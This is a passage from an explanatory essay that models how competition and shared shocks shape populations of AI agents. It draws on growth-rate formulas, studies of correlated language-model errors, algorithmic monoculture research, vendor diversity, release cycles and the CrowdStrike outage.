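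A helpful instance does worse in normal times and better after a failure, as the hedged trading agent does, so the Brennan–Lo formula applies. If people offer restoration but no rewards in normal times, the fastest-growing lineage has a share of helpful instances equal to

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1),

again limited to values between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure per generation, h is the amount of restoration people provide to an instance they choose to restore, and a is the amount the lineage can provide for itself. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The next term accounts for restoration that people give to unhelpful instances by mistake, and the last for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

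Because both of those terms reduce the share, it can never exceed p/c. If failures have a 2 percent chance per generation and helping costs 10 percent of earnings, at most 20 percent of instances will help, and only with perfect targeting and no self-restoration. If s is 0.95, the share falls to about 15 percent, and if s is below about 0.855, it falls to zero. If s is 0.95 and the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share is only about 4 percent. If the lineage can restore itself at least a fifth as well as people can, it has no reason to help even if their targeting is perfect.

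Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If helpful instances receive enough extra reward to make up for what they lose by helping, the lineage that always helps grows fastest, even without shocks.

Lo and Zhao assume that instances choose independently. If they all act alike, either the whole lineage helps or none of it does. With the same 2 percent chance of failure and 10 percent cost, a lineage that helps then grows faster than one that doesn't only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4 percent, even when the lineage can't restore itself.

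A lineage might also invest in its own backups. In the model, once giving up the same earnings provides more protection through backups than through helping others, the best lineage stops helping entirely but continues to hedge. Competition could therefore favor AI systems that are well hedged but not particularly useful to anyone else.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values, with failure chances between 0.1 and 5 percent, costs between 2 and 50 percent, and no self-restoration. Selection favored some helping in 7.9 percent of them. The share rose to 48.5 percent when targeting accuracy was high. These percentages describe the assumed combinations, not real-world probabilities, because nobody has a record of shared AI failures from which to estimate p.

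### Small lineages and short horizons

The calculation for independent risk assumes many copies, because losses don't average out over only a few. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated agents that inherited a choice of gamble. An agent with value χ received 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so every gamble had an average payoff of 1. Each agent gambled once in its lifetime, independently of the others. In populations of 100, the average χ evolved to 0.69, a safer gamble than the 0.5 expected if selection had no effect. The preference for safer gambles appeared only in populations below about 1,000.

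A population of 16,384 agents divided into 128 groups also evolved to be cautious, no matter how many agents moved between groups. By analogy, AI agents that compete within many small markets might benefit from hedging even if they share no risk.

Under shared risk, small lineages also may not survive long enough to benefit from a high long-run rate. Two shocks in a row leave the mixed trading lineage with 32 percent of its copies and the all-hedged lineage with 64 percent. If the developer needs half of its original customers to cover fixed costs, the all-hedged lineage is the safer choice despite its slightly lower rate. Tal and Tran simulated competing lineages that died out if they fell below a minimum size. As long as extinction was unlikely, the strategy with the highest long-run rate remained the equilibrium, meaning neither lineage could gain by switching. When the minimum size was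 high, the equilibrium sometimes moved to a different strategy or disappeared.

The hedged lineage's advantage can also take many generations to appear. The lean lineage stays ahead until the first shock, which sets it back so far that it needs 20 normal generations to catch up. If the two start at equal size, the lean lineage has a 53 percent chance of being larger after six generations, but only about a 2 percent chance after 100. A buyer or investor who compares them after six generations is therefore slightly more likely than not to find the lean agent ahead. Which agent wins depends on how quickly selection acts relative to the time between shocks, as well as on which lineage has the higher long-run growth rate.

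Shared risk does no special harm in one setting, a model by Robatto and Szentes that Robson and Robalino describe. In this model, individuals reproduce continuously, age has no effect on births or deaths, and the environment switches between good and bad periods. A population whose growth rate fluctuates in this way grows as fast in the long run as one with a steady rate equal to the average. The difference between shared and independent risk usually returns if fertility or mortality depends on age, and it also returns if a shock destroys many copies at once. For example, if sudden losses of 95 percent strike copies separately, they lower the lineage's growth rate by 0.95 times their average frequency. If they strike all copies together, they lower it by 3.0 times that frequency.

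### Hedgers that are also maximizers

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, asked which preferences make a population grow fastest under shared risk. If every individual must have the same preferences, the population grows fastest when they all maximize expected logarithms, as the careful bettor does.

A population of maximizers with different attitudes to risk can do better. Suppose everyone must choose between a safe option that leaves one offspring and a gamble that leaves either 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. Everyone who takes the gamble in a given generation gets the same result. If everyone chooses alike, the population does not grow in the long run, because the safe option leaves its size unchanged and the gamble's good and bad results cancel out (4 × 0.25 = 1). If half choose the gamble in each generation, the population grows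 by a factor of 2.5 in good generations and shrinks by a factor of 0.625 in bad ones, for a long-run growth factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per generation.

Heller and Nehama found that a population grows at close to the best possible rate when its members' attitudes to risk are spread evenly, from caring only about the average outcome to being twice as risk-averse as the logarithmic maximizer. Everyone in this population maximizes expected utility.

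Random choice can produce the same split, but an individual that strictly prefers to randomize is not an expected-utility maximizer, because such a maximizer never values a coin toss between two options above both options. A fixed rule can also produce the split. A developer could give every new copy a serial number and have those ending in 0 or 1 obey the rule of conduct while the others complete the task. No copy has to calculate anything, and the lineage grows exactly as fast as one whose copies reach the same 80/20 split by sophisticated reasoning.

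The calculation may even be a disadvantage if its inputs are wrong. Tal and Tran note that gamblers and investors often stake less than Kelly's fraction, partly because errors in their estimates can lead them to bet too much. Suppose a developer of trading agents has seen few shocks and puts their chance at 2 percent when it is really 10. Using the Brennan–Lo formula, the developer hedges only 8 percent of copies, and the lineage grows at 0.137. A rival that routinely hedges every copy grows at 0.214. Overestimating the danger reduces growth much less. A developer who puts the chance at 20 percent also hedges every copy, and the lineage grows at 0.214 instead of the 0.221 it would reach with a correct estimate.

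## Measuring how often agents fail together

In the trading example, the all-hedged lineage outgrows the all-lean one if copies share the risk in more than about 35 percent of generations. No one has such a figure for real AI systems, but researchers can give many models the same tasks and count how often they fail on the same ones. They often summarize the result as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely and 1 if the agents always fail together.

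### From a correlation to an effective number

Suppose N agents each have a result with variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is Nσ² for the agents taken singly, plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves ρσ² as it was. The average of M independent agents has variance σ²/M, so the correlated group is worth

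N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. This is the effective number, and *The Universe of Universes* (2026) uses the same formula for groups of language models. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of 10 agents | Effective number of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

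If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, an insurer that covers a thousand agents has spread its risk no better than one that covers two agents that fail independently.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates ρ from data. Five models voted on whether software packages involved cryptography. The variance of the vote counts was 1.17, about 3.1 times the 0.38 expected from independent votes. Dividing five by 3.1 gives an effective number of 1.6 independent models, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.52. But this calculation includes correct votes, so it would count five perfect models as one because they always agree. An estimate of shared risk has to use the correlation between the models' failures.

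Even a correlation between failures can mislead, because it describes pairs of agents, while growth depends on how many fail at once. Suppose each copy of the trading agent has a 10 percent chance of a shock per generation, with a correlation of 0.5 between copies. This could happen if shocks hit either all copies or none in half of the generations, and hit each copy independently in the rest. The hedged lineage then grows at 0.218 and the lean one at 0.185. But the correlation would be the same if shocks came only in two generations out of eleven on average, and each hit a random 55 percent of the copies. In that case the lean lineage grows at 0.268 and the hedged one at 0.219, because enough lean copies survive each shock for the lineage to recover. Measurements of shared risk should therefore also include the size of the worst joint failures.

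### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that correlated decisions can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other recruiter's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

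For a simple case, suppose only one of three applicants is good. A recruiter ranks that person first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own recruiter** | 42% | 36% |
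| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm gives a firm better odds whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 percent chance, but would have had 42 percent if both had kept their recruiters. One recruiter may notice the good applicant when the other doesn't, but the algorithm makes the same mistake for both firms.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect, if two conditions hold. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and better when its rival ranks less accurately. Several standard models of ranking error meet both conditions, but some do not. In one, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking.

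The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4 percent, and in a three-firm case, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Still, the example shows that competition can remove independence even when everyone would gain from keeping it. If a firm returns to its own recruiter while its rival uses the algorithm, its chance drops from 40 to 36 percent, and part of the benefit of this hedge goes to its rival.

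### How often rival models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One dataset, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 42 percent of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 13 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

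For a third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of resumes and job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human raters, since a mistaken human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

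Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors more directly than agreement on wrong answers does, since agreement does not show how often two models are wrong at the same time or by how much. In the study, 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Averaging the answers of all 15 models did not reduce their shared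 bias, whereas averaging 15 models with independent biases would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.9. Repeated runs of a single model varied independently around its usual answer, so averaging them removes the random variation but not any error in the usual answer.

Better models may not always converge in how they fail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compares 12 newer models on commonsense questions with misleading cues. The five pairs with the most similar failures consisted entirely of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed most differently from the rest.

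### Copies that try to differ

The best mixture of lean and hedged agents requires copies to act differently in the same generation. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this when they have an incentive to. It distinguishes primary monoculture, which is similarity without any incentive to match, from strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust how similar they are in response to incentives.

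The researchers put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color, to 16 models and 301 people. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the rest would earn a reward for giving a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
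|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

People and models both responded to the incentives, but copies of a model had much more trouble making different choices than people did. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, still made the same choice 93 percent of the time. In their written reasoning, models often described a suitable strategy, such as choosing something obscure, but copies that reason alike may arrive at the same obscure choice. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced matches by only two percentage points.

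Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, somewhat reduced matches between copies. Having each model list up to 100 possible answers and then pick one at random reduced matches to 12 percent.

For a developer who wants 69 percent of copies to hedge, assigning behavior by serial number is therefore more reliable than asking each copy to choose at random with those odds. But naming cities is very different from managing money, so language-model traders need their own tests.

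### Shared difficulty or shared flaws

Hard questions can make unrelated models fail together. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and two models each miss 90 percent of the hard questions and 10 percent of the easy ones. Suppose also that among questions of the same difficulty, neither model's mistakes depend on the other's. Each model misses half of the test, so if their failures were independent across the whole test, both would miss the same question 25 percent of the time. Instead, they do so 41 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.64.

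In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for this on data from the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns the result into a probability. The researchers then correlated the errors that the formula did not explain. Most models appeared strongly correlated when the formula left out dᵢ, but including it shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative.

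The adjustment can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation nearly disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

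Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models form a monoculture. The Hugging Face models, which come from a wider range of developers, fell into two clusters that matched shared developers and model families better than they matched accuracy or subject matter. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the purpose. If a market crash is too hard for every agent, they all go bankrupt even if they share no flaw, so a lineage's growth rate depends on the unadjusted rate of joint failure. The adjusted correlation is more useful to someone choosing a backup model, because it identifies pairs that fail together more often than difficulty explains. Difficulty also depends on which agents take the test, since a crash that ruins every lean agent may be easy for one that holds cash.

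### A defense of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. They mostly discuss hiring.

The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. The runner-up at one firm can be the next firm's first choice. They think an interview that doesn't lead to a job has little value, so they would probably not be very concerned that some applicants in Kim and colleagues' simulation get no interviews.

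They also find that concerns about people's control over their own prospects count both for and against using a single algorithm. It may be easier to game, but it reduces the advantage of applicants who can afford to apply to many firms.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information when independent evaluators no longer catch each other's mistakes. They reply that a single algorithm, called an ensemble, could combine the scores of many. In their simulations, firms that all used the ensemble hired slightly better candidates than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms sharing an ordinary algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an ensemble may be impractical, since someone still has to build all the algorithms it combines.

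They suggest that the most compelling objection may be a failure to explore. If a good option does badly at first by chance, everyone who relies on the same record may abandon it, while groups with separate records each have a chance of sticking with it. They prove that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options. Buyers could abandon hedged agents in this way if they all consult one ranking based on calm years.

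Hedden and Raghavan do not examine the objection from rare shocks, and their argument about jobs does not apply to such shocks. A fixed number of vacancies limits how many applicants can be left out, but any number of trading agents can fail on the same day. An ensemble averages out independent errors, but it also leads every firm to act on the same score, even when that score is wrong.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

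In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their results concern yes-or-no classification and depend on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in the training procedure, so training again on the same data with new random choices can help. Suppose one training run misclassifies a case with probability q, where q is below one half. Suppose also that, with the random choices held fixed, switching to a new sample of data changes the prediction with probability at most r. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a share 1 − √r of possible datasets, the probability that k runs all misclassify the case is at most

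(2q + √r)ᵏ.

When q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the probability that all three runs fail is at most 2.7 percent for at least 90 percent of datasets.

Other errors come from gaps in the data. If a situation makes up a share p of all cases, a dataset of n independent records contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of a situation that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Every model trained on that dataset may fail in the same way, and retraining on the same data cannot supply the missing information. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1 percent takes about 4,600 records. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that lowering the chance of joint failure to γ can require multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

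Independent datasets work much better. If three models trained on separate data each have a 10 percent chance of failing on a case, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1 percent. Even with a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves can produce fewer joint failures than training one model on all of it and using that model twice.

Rare shocks probably resemble the gaps this theory describes. Agents trained on data from a decade without a crash all lack experience of crashes, and a million more records from that decade would not help much, because they are not independent samples of the conditions the agents will face.

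### What a second vendor adds

The number of vendors a buyer uses is a poor guide to how well it is protected from shared failures, though buying from several is a common precaution. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the failures of two agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.92. At that correlation, if each agent fails 10 percent of the time, both fail together 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Giving one agent a different model lowered the correlation in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from another vendor did not consistently lower it further, though the experiment tried only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another.

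*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that vendors' models resemble each other because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on or distill from common models, and test against the same benchmarks. The 15 small models that made numerical estimates fit this account, since models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six labs on 41 questions. Of the questions that at least one model missed, 47 percent were missed by at least four of the six. The test was small and had no baseline for question difficulty, so it cannot show how much of the overlap comes from shared flaws.

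*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs from different models fail together less often than programs from the same model. But majority voting among programs brought less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a more encouraging result by Ron and colleagues, in which voting among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

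Buyers could choose a second model by measuring how it fails rather than by who sells it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses only the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce their answers. On ten benchmarks, models it estimated to be more similar were more often wrong together, and groups chosen for their differences agreed on the same wrong answer less often. A buyer would have to repeat the measurements whenever a vendor updates its model. Benchmarks also contain few situations like a market crash, in which two agents that normally make different mistakes could both fail because they rely on the same price feed.

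## Comparing the time between shocks with the speed of selection

A higher long-run growth rate helps a hedged lineage only if the lineage still exists when a shock comes. Between shocks its market share shrinks, and its developer may abandon it. Whether it lasts depends on how many generations usually pass between shocks and how far selection moves the population in each generation.

### Losing ground in quiet generations

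Suppose the lean and hedged trading agents start with equal numbers of copies, and all copies face the same shocks. In a generation without a shock, the ratio of lean to hedged copies rises by a factor of 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15. After ten such generations the ratio is 4.18, so lean agents make up 81 percent of the population. If each generation has a 10 percent chance of a shock, the probability of ten in a row without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

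A shock multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, which undoes about 19 quiet generations of the lean lineage's gains. If it comes right after the ten quiet generations, the lean share drops from 81 to 21 percent. But this reversal requires that someone still runs the hedged agent. Suppose its developer discontinues it once its market share falls below some minimum:

| Minimum share | Quiet generations needed to fall below it | Chance of this before the first shock, if shocks have a 10% chance | The same, if shocks have a 5% chance |
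|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 10% | 16 | 19% | 44% |
| 5% | 21 | 11% | 34% |
| 1% | 33 | 3% | 18% |

The hedged lineage has the higher long-run growth rate in both of the last two columns, though only barely in the 5 percent column. Faster selection makes it more likely to exit early. If buyers also switch to whichever agent did better last time, so that the ratio rises by 33 percent per quiet generation instead of 15, the hedged agent's share falls below 5 percent after 11 quiet generations. With a 10 percent chance of a shock per generation, the probability that no shock comes before then rises from 11 to 31 percent.

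Even if both lineages survive, chance can still obscure the difference in their growth rates. Lo and Zhao prove that the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes changes on average by the difference in their long-run growth rates each generation, with random fluctuations that grow with the square root of the number of generations. For the trading agents, the hedged lineage's expected lead exceeds one standard deviation of these fluctuations only after about 35 generations. If the hedged lineage starts at a hundredth of the lean one's size, it needs at least 31 generations on average to catch up.

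Hedges against rare environments are harder to establish in small populations. According to *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007), evolution favors hedging by a ratio of at least R only if approximately sN > ln R and θN > √R, where N is the population size, s is the advantage of the hedge in the rare environment, and θ is the rate at which that environment occurs. For hedging to be favored 100 to 1 in a population of 1,000, the rare environment must occur more than about once every 100 generations.

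A hedge that barely slows growth can last much longer. Some bacteria survive antibiotics through persistence: a tiny fraction of cells lie dormant and survive a dose that kills the rest. Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, examined 12 populations of *E. coli* that had grown without antibiotics for 22 years. Eleven had kept their level of persistence. The reason is uncertain. Daily periods of starvation may have helped to preserve it, but keeping so few cells dormant also slows a population's growth very little. If a precaution reduced an AI lineage's growth factor by only 0.1 percent, the lineage would take more than 2,900 quiet generations to fall from half the population to 5 percent.

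Investors are often tempted to cancel expensive hedges. In 2017 the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) hired two firms to run investments that lose a little in most years and pay out a lot in a stock market crash. It decided to end the program in October 2019 and missed a payout of more than $1 billion the following March, according to Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind*. The magazine's sources partly blamed a misunderstanding of the hedge, which CalPERS had compared with the whole fund's benchmark. Ben Meng, the chief investment officer, replied that the fund had better alternatives and that recent results were a poor way to judge the decision.

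The two sides also disagreed about the price. In BloombergQuint's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*, Meng puts the annual cost at 3 to 5 percent of the amount protected, while Universa, one of the two firms, puts its own at 1 to 1.5 percent. The missed payout was about 20 percent of the roughly $5 billion protected. With a payout of that size, the hedge breaks even on average if a comparable crash comes once every 13 to 20 years at Universa's price, or once every four to seven years at Meng's. The program ran for less than three years, which is too short to tell which of these crash rates is more accurate.

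### What a shorter release cycle changes

Suppose the trading agents' growth factors describe annual releases, and developers switch to quarterly ones. If shocks are as frequent per year as before, the chance of a shock in each generation falls from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9^(1/4) = 2.6 percent. This is below the 4.9 percent at which the two lineages grow equally fast, so the lean agent would gain the advantage if the gains and losses per generation stayed the same, but a shorter generation may change both.

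| Release cycle | Lean and hedged factors, normal generation | Lean and hedged factors, shock | Long-run rate per year, lean | Long-run rate per year, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 1.5 and 1.3 | 0.05 and 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.214 |
| Quarterly, same growth per release | 1.5 and 1.3 | 0.05 and 0.8 | 1.268 | 0.999 |
| Quarterly, same growth per year | 1.107 and 1.068 | 0.05 and 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.232 |
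| Quarterly, same growth per year, smaller losses | 1.107 and 1.068 | 0.473 and 0.946 | 0.317 | 0.250 |

If releases attract customers, growth per release stays the same. Lean agents then grow fast enough between shocks to make up for their losses, and their share of the population rises from half to 99.7 percent in ten years without a shock. If customers instead arrive at the same pace however often the developer updates the product, the lean share still rises to only 81 percent over those ten years, and the hedged lineage keeps its long-run advantage.

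In the last row, damage builds up over a year, but a new release can stop it after one quarter. The lean lineage then keeps 47 percent of its copies instead of 5 percent, so it has less need for the hedge. A crash that bankrupts customers in an afternoon is over before the next release, whether developers update annually or quarterly. The release cycle therefore has to be compared with both the time between shocks and the time a shock takes to do its damage.

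### Adapting by selection, learning and search

Developers can also change a lineage's behavior without waiting for a better one to outgrow it. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population can adapt to a lasting change. As in the earlier example of probability matching, individuals choose between two actions, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. In a numerical example, the chance that the environment rewards the first action rises from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already takes that action 60 percent of the time, while the others still take it 40 percent of the time. Their outdated behavior lowers their long-run growth rate by

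Δ = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081.

In Darwinian evolution, behavior stays fixed within each lineage, and the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other. The better lineage must first become common, which takes roughly ln(10,000)/Δ = 114 generations here. After that, the population's lost growth declines at a rate of 2Δ per generation. If no lineage has the new behavior at the start, the population never adapts.

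In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also pass on what they learn. In each generation, the outdated lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior. The lost growth then declines at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ), and the population can adapt even if nobody has the new behavior at first.

Agent-directed evolution adds search to learning. The agent generates several variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a fixed limit. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. Search always speeds up adaptation, but each additional variant helps less than the one before.

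Lo and Zhao's ranking theorem states that agent-directed evolution has the highest long-run rate of adaptation, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, provided that

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

The expected times to adapt have the same ranking if the target is strict enough. In the example, the condition requires that learning close more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. With λ at 10 percent, reducing the lost growth to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 145 generations by selection alone, 22 with learning, 6.2 with learning and one variant per generation, and 3.9 with learning and ten variants. With λ at 1 percent, the condition fails, and the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one.

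These speeds assume that the developer's tests reward the right behavior. Suppose hedging is the right choice in 10 percent of generations, but a developer's tests reward it in only 2 percent of trials. Learning and search will quickly produce a lineage that hedges 2 percent of its copies. A lineage that hedges 10 percent grows faster by 0.084 per generation, but if it starts at a hundredth of the first lineage's size, it needs at least 55 generations on average to overtake the first.

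### How fast releases can protect a lineage

A developer who finds a weakness can patch every deployed copy within hours, whereas the corn growers of 1970 had to wait until spring. Developers can also simulate crashes before release and drop the candidates that fail, so selection can act on performance in shocks even in years without shocks.

Biological models suggest that fast adaptation can replace hedging. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (2015), Botero, Weissing and colleagues simulated organisms in a fluctuating climate, varying how many generations each climate cycle lasted and how well the organisms could predict conditions. When the climate changed slowly relative to a generation, populations kept up through ordinary mutation and selection. When it changed quickly but predictably, individuals adjusted in response to warning signs. Hedging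 evolved when change was fast and hard to predict. By analogy, shorter release cycles let developers keep up with more kinds of change, but not with a crash that lasts an hour.

Reacting after a shock can work even without warning. *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* compares organisms that become dormant after conditions worsen with organisms that keep some offspring dormant at all times. The first strategy does well when conditions rarely change, while constant hedging does well when they change moderately often, especially if bad periods are very harsh.

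Relying on quick adaptation is also risky. In Botero and colleagues' simulations, populations often collapsed when environmental change required a different way of coping, such as hedging instead of responding to warning signs. A market whose developers have always patched problems in time may likewise have few hedged agents left when a shock comes that the developers cannot patch in time.

### How a fast update spread a fault

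Updates can also cause shocks. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows version of Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. The failure took television stations off the air, led hospitals to cancel appointments and disrupted air travel, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

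The update contained rules for recognizing new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this type of rule was defined with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific match there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

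CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the new type of rule had passed a stress test in March and that four sets of these rules had then worked as expected in March and April. Neither the test nor those rules used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence about it, and more updates of the same kind would not have been either.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair machines that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows installations to be back online. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected. The company already released new versions of the program itself in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution covered the rapid updates. Afterward, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for them too and gave customers more control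 over when to install them.

The failure involved conventional software, and CrowdStrike distinguishes these rules from the AI models in Falcon. But developers who update many copies of an AI agent at once face the same risk, and it grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 0.1 percent chance of disabling every copy, the chance of that happening within a year is 0.1 percent with annual updates and 31 percent with daily ones. Releasing updates in stages hedges against this risk, since a fault may show up while most copies still run the old version. However, most customers then wait longer for protection against new attacks.

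### Whether anyone survives to learn

The CrowdStrike failure was recoverable because the company, its staff and its customers were still there to find the fault and restore the machines. Fast iteration helps after a shock like this, but not after one that destroys everyone able to build the next version. A lineage with a 1 percent chance of total, permanent loss per generation has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, however well it grows in the other generations.

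Some shocks fall between these cases, putting a lineage into decline but leaving it some time to adapt. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population that would otherwise die out adapts quickly enough to survive. The population's size follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the old type dwindles and rising as a better-adapted type, rare at first, takes over.

Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, calculate the chance of rescue after a sudden, lasting change. Suppose a population of N₀ individuals now shrinks by a fraction r per generation, while a rare variant has an advantage s large enough to grow. A share p₀ of the population already has the variant, and mutation produces it at a rate u. The population starts with N₀p₀ copies of the variant and can expect about N₀u/r new ones before it dies out. Each copy has a chance of about 2(s − r) of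 escaping early loss through bad luck. The chance of rescue is therefore roughly

1 − e^(−2(s − r) · N₀ · (p₀ + u/r)).

For example, if the number of deployed agents falls from 10,000 by 5 percent per generation after a change in the market, and a hedged variant would grow by 5 percent, then r is 0.05 and s is 0.10. If one copy in 100,000 turns into that variant by chance each generation, the chance of rescue is 18 percent. If 20 of the agents were already hedged when the market changed, the chance is 89 percent. A small hedged minority can thus be valuable even if it is far below the share that maximizes long-run growth.

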